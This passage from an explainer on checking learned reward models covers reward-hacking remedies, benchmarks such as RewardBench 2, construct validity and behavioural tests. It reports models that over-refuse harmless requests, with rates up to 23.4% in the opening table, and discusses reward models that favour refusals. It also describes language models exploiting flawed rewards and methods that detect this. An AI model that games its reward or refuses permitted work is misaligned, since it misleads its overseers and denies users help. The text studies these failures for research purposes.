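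| Remedy | Gap | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Clipping the reward | 1.48 | 19.5% |
| Stronger penalty for leaving the starting model | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Length penalty | 1.32 | 16.8% |
| Compressed reward model, without the distance penalty | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| Penalising exploited features | 0.41 | 8.2% |

The model also refused slightly more of the requests it should refuse, 91.2% instead of 89.8%. The comparison favours the new method, though, because that method had labelled examples of the kinds of hacking the test measured. Beigi and colleagues say it needs about 100 to 500 such examples, so it may miss forms of hacking nobody has noticed yet. It also works only after a flawed model has finished training.

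Yang and colleagues leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one item does not always earn reward. They don't need to know in advance what the model will exploit. Leaving out about half the items raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. But this only slowed the decline, and the science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 when the full rubric was used. Leaving out 60% of the items made the medical result slightly worse than using them all. The peak scores were almost the same with and without the remedy, so stopping training at the peak would have worked about as well. However, the researchers needed the stronger judge to find the peak, and it cost 20 times as much as the one used in training.

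## How can a learned reward be checked when no true one is available?

The tests so far compare a learned reward with the true reward in a simulation, or with a stronger reward model or judge that stands in for people. Nobody knows the true reward of a real passenger or firefighter, so designers have to rely on indirect evidence.

### What success in a simulation leaves open

A simulation tests whether the algorithm recovers people's rewards if they judge and choose as the model assumes. In the road and firefighting experiments, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues wrote the true rewards themselves and derived both the labels and the simulated people's choices from them, without any human error. In their later grouping experiments, the simulated firefighters did make mistakes, and even in the rational runs one action in ten was random. But the error rate was fixed, while real firefighters probably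 make more mistakes when the fire is worse.

The test is worth running because an algorithm that fails under such conditions is unlikely to work on people. But a perfect score for comfort on the roads shows only that the model recovered the researchers' rule that fast roads are uncomfortable, and passengers may disagree with that rule.

Studies of language models often simulate people too. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) replaces human judges with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The model scores two answers, converts the scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and uses that probability to pick one at random. The paper argues that the results should carry over to people because this model is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models being trained, so its choices are complex. But the simulated choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula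 exactly, so the study can't show what happens when people's choices don't.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning algorithms from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the algorithms on people other than themselves. In the paper's own experiment, human raters often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true rewards. Agents trained on human ratings still did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones, so success with simulated ratings can carry over to human ratings.

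In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of behaviour in robotics tasks. To help with close calls, the screen showed each segment's total "true" reward, as defined by the programmer. In some comparisons, most volunteers still preferred the segment with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The programmer's reward therefore didn't capture everything the volunteers cared about.

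When feedback comes from real people, the target is uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and variable between annotators. When a reward model disagrees with a person's answer, the model may be wrong, the person may have made a mistake, or the two may reflect different people's views.

### Predicting people's choices

The most common check is to hold back some of people's comparisons and count how many the reward model predicts correctly. This tests whether the model generalizes to new pairs, but it misses errors on pairs unlike those in the dataset. That is how the firefighting rewards learned from fixed data passed their test and then produced useless policies. The count also doesn't show whether 75% accuracy, say, is poor or close to the best possible.

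Measuring how often judges agree helps establish the highest accuracy a reward model could reach. Suppose that in every pair, 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% the other. A model that always picks the majority's favourite predicts a randomly chosen person's answer 80% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing who is answering. Two randomly chosen people agree in only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, so the agreement rate is lower than the highest possible accuracy, which can be calculated from it.

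When Fu and colleagues checked their judge model, two of the researchers agreed with each other on 78% of the pairs. Suppose people in general agreed that often. The highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting one person's answers would then be about 87% if all pairs were equally controversial, but only 78% if people were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest. A model that predicted 75% of answers might therefore be close to the maximum.

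Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' coherence measure can play the same role for a single named value, provided that the judgements come from people. In the Swiss train study, they came from the researchers' own rules. If 70% of passengers call one ride safer and 30% choose the other, a shared reward can match at most 70% of their answers about that pair.

People can also agree and be wrong. If nearly all passengers believed that a slower car is always safer, a reward model could reach the ceiling by learning their mistake.

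### Reward-model benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions whose makers have already decided which answers are right. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) succeeds the most widely used benchmark for reward models. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For most prompts, the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The best model at publication averaged 84.1%, with 96.7% on safety but 66.3% on following precise instructions.

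Researchers were still using RewardBench 2 in late 2026. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses it along with RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of answers that test factual and logical correctness. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) is a benchmark for reward models that judge research reports.

Developers use these benchmark scores to choose a reward model, but whether a high score leads to good results depends on how they use the model. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions from seven test sets, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and average result. Such a strong correlation is plausible because the benchmark tests almost the same task, picking a good answer from a fixed set.

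Benchmark accuracy is a less reliable guide when a reward model is used for training, because training changes the answers it has to score. When Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 of the reward models, the benchmark identified the worst ones but did little to distinguish the rest. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to about the same quality. Some high-scoring reward models also helped very little because they were built from a different starting model than the one being trained. The researchers conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

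Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer one explanation, which is that some errors do no harm and a few even help. Suppose a language model gives the best answer, worth 1 point, 1% of the time. It gives a mediocre answer, worth 0.8, 20% of the time, and otherwise gives bad answers worth −1. The average reward is −0.62. In the simplest version of their theory, training pushes each answer up in proportion to its probability times its lead over the average:

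best answer: 0.01 × (1 + 0.62) = 0.016

mediocre answer: 0.20 × (0.8 + 0.62) = 0.284

The push towards the mediocre answer is more than 17 times as strong, so the model can get stuck there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would prevent this, but the error would lower its ranking accuracy. Errors about answers that already score below average usually do little harm, because training makes those answers rarer anyway.

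Shang and colleagues then trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They devised a measure of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below average. This measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 is hard to distinguish from chance. They judged quality by another reward model's score, although they saw similar trends with a GPT model as the judge.

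Benchmarks closer to a reward model's intended use may better predict how well a language model trained with it performs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. Scores on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in quality after training. Scores on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%.

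*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of PPO training, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks of personal preferences. This is weak evidence, because the printed correlations are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and with six, a correlation of 0.37 or more occurs by chance about one time in four.

When a judge model explains its verdicts, checking the explanations seems to help. A judge that prefers the safer answer because it is longer gets the verdict right, but it will reward length during training. In *R-Align* (2026), a judge's share of correct verdicts only weakly predicted the quality of the model trained with it. A score that also took the judge's reasons into account correlated with quality at 0.947 on one benchmark.

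### A driving test for values

A tester can pick a few questions that separate good agents from bad ones instead of using a large general benchmark. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a driving test. In one of its examples, an agent on a small grid gets 50 points for reaching a green square, loses 1 point for each white square and loses 50 for each blue one, which is water. Two questions are enough to test the agent. The first checks that it would rather go to the green square than wander over more white ones, and the second that it would rather cross white squares than blue ones. Any agent that passes will act correctly everywhere on that grid if its reward is a weighted sum of the same features and it always acts to maximise that reward.

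The proof also assumes that the tester knows the person's reward. When nobody can write it down, Brown and colleagues first estimate it from the person's comparisons and then build the test from the same comparisons. In a driving simulation with a synthetic person, one test of six questions, selected from 100 comparisons, correctly classified every candidate reward as aligned or misaligned. In a pilot with real people's answers, the test was right 72% of the time. The pilot was small, but the drop illustrates how much easier synthetic people are to work with than real ones.

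A tester can apply the same test directly to a reward model by checking which of two trajectories it scores higher. The tester then doesn't have to assume that an agent acts consistently on its reward.

The grid test covers only one environment. On the map with three routes, a single choice between the city and the highway is enough to test an agent against the traveller who weights efficiency at 2 and sustainability at 1. Any agent with positive weights that picks the highway over the city will also pick it over the country road, which is worse than the highway on both values. But an agent that weights the two values equally also passes, even though it would avoid a new road that saves one unit of time for 1.5 extra units of fuel, and the traveller would take that road.

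### Does a "safety" score measure safety?

Psychologists have long tested for attributes that nobody can observe directly, which they call *constructs*. A test has *construct validity* if there is good evidence that its scores measure the construct it is named after. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces the idea to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who introduced it in 1955 for attributes with no single criterion to check against. Construct validity differs from *reliability*, which means getting the same result under the same conditions. A reward model that always gives the same trip the same score is perfectly reliable, even if it measures the wrong thing.

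In 1995, Samuel Messick described two main threats to construct validity. A test can leave out part of the construct, or its scores can depend on something outside it. The safety questions in RewardBench 2 could have the first problem. Each compares one reply that declines a request with three that comply, so a reward model that simply preferred refusals could score almost perfectly. The questions don't test whether the model also prefers refusals when requests are harmless, which would be a fault.

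*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the main kinds of validity evidence. *Content* evidence shows that a test covers the whole construct. *Convergent* evidence shows that its scores agree with other measures of the same construct. *Discriminant* evidence shows that the scores don't simply follow measures of something else. *Criterion* evidence links the scores to outcomes outside the test, such as later performance.

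*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) provides an example of such evidence. Scores on its test of people's knowledge of AI correlated at 0.58 with an existing set of questions on the subject and at 0.42 with a later quiz. They correlated at only 0.04 with people's ratings of their own knowledge, so the test measures something other than confidence.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models quite differently. Whether a language model did the scoring was a better predictor of two benchmarks' similarity than whether they tested the same concept.

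Scores on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, for example, two people go to the gym together and the model is asked which one is strong, though the text doesn't say. A model that picks one of them may be prejudiced or may reason poorly. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations between benchmarks don't prove that a benchmark is bad, because safety may consist of several separate things. If so, a single safety reward has to combine them, and someone has to decide how much each one counts.

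### Safety or low speed?

Suppose experts are shown pairs of drives and pick the safer one in each pair. In 95% of the pairs, one car drives through a town at 30 km/h and the other at 80 km/h. In the remaining 5%, one car keeps up with motorway traffic at 110 km/h, at a good distance from the car in front, while the other drives at 40 km/h and lorries swerve around it. A reward equal to the negative of speed predicts 95% of the experts' answers but gets every motorway pair wrong.

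Before anyone can test for this, they need to say what safety includes. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) discusses the argument that validation has to start from a precise version of the concept, because a loose one gives the test nothing definite to match. Does safety cover only the passengers, or pedestrians too? Is hard braking unsafe or just uncomfortable? Speed does affect safety, so a good safety reward shouldn't ignore it. The following evidence would show that the reward also measures the rest:

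| Evidence | A reward for safety | A reward for low speed |
|---|---|---|
| Content: change one thing at a time | Responds to distance, signalling, pedestrians and ice | Responds only to speed |
| Discriminant: same speed, different danger | Prefers the less dangerous drive | Gives both the same score |
| Discriminant: same danger, different speed | Gives both about the same score | Prefers the slower drive |
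| Convergent: driving instructors' ratings | Agrees with them, even among drives at the same speed | Agrees only where slower drives are safer |
| Criterion: later crashes | Predicts them among drivers of similar speed | Predicts nothing among such drivers |
| Behaviour: an agent that has to reach its destination | Keeps up with motorway traffic | Crawls along the motorway |

The tests at equal speed and equal danger are the easiest to run because a tester can construct the pairs in a simulator and score them immediately, though experts still have to judge which drives are equally dangerous. The crash test is the most convincing, but it is also the slowest because crashes are rare.

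### Which features drive the score?

A tester can also examine how the reward model computes its scores. This is easy in the road model, which has only three weights. For a neural network, the tester can split the score into contributions from readable features, as Beigi and colleagues did to find reward hacking. This works because the last step of such a reward model is normally a weighted sum. If a second network can describe the input to that step as a mixture of features, each feature's contribution to the score can be calculated separately.

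Beigi and colleagues tested whether the features they had flagged could identify answers that hacked the reward. Given one hacked answer and one normal answer, their method ranked the hacked one as more suspicious 86% to 91% of the time. A method that checked only for unusually high rewards did so 58% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The reconstructed reward's scores correlated with those of the original reward model at 0.89 or higher, but its features may still differ from the original's. A developer with the original reward model could avoid this by splitting its scores directly.

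Even then, someone has to name the features, usually by reading the answers in which each is strongest. The names raise the question of construct validity again, because a feature labeled "caution" might really respond to the word "however". The tests in the table can also help check the names. If a feature labeled "danger" stays the same when a pedestrian steps into the road, the label is wrong.

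### Is behaviour the only test that matters?

The people an agent serves can also judge what it does. They may notice faults that no designer thought to represent with a feature, such as the clumsiness that bothered the volunteers in the robotics study. Asking them about one value at a time helps. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that a single "success" score can mix up whether an agent handled the task, whether it followed the rules and whether it was right to commit to an action. Likewise, a passenger's overall rating of a ride doesn't show whether the safety reward or the comfort reward is at fault. The road and firefighting experiments did not include human judgments, because all the people in them were simulated.

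Such reviews are a poor way to find rare failures. If reviewers watch 300 randomly chosen trips and see nothing dangerous, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of trips are dangerous. A taxi fleet making 10,000 trips a day could still have almost 100 dangerous ones.

One view is that behaviour is the only test that matters, because passengers in a self-driving car are affected by what it does, not by its internal scores. Brown and colleagues define alignment by behaviour, calling an agent aligned if its policy is the best one under the person's reward, whatever its own reward may be. Several rewards can also explain the same behaviour, as Yu and colleagues note, so it may be pointless to insist on finding the right one.

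A wrong reward can produce good behaviour in familiar settings and then fail in new ones. The agent with equal weights acts perfectly until the new road opens. The Shanghai learner reproduced drivers' routes exactly, even though its weights were wrong. A reward for low speed looks like a reward for safety until the car leaves town.

A defender of the behavioural view can answer that the tester should then try more settings. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify an agent for every environment with the same states and the same human reward. But the tester has to know that reward and be able to find out what the agent would do in every state. In practice, testers can try only some of the possible settings, and inspecting the learned reward can help them choose which. If a car's safety score turns out to depend almost entirely on speed, they should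 test the car on a motorway before anyone rides in it.
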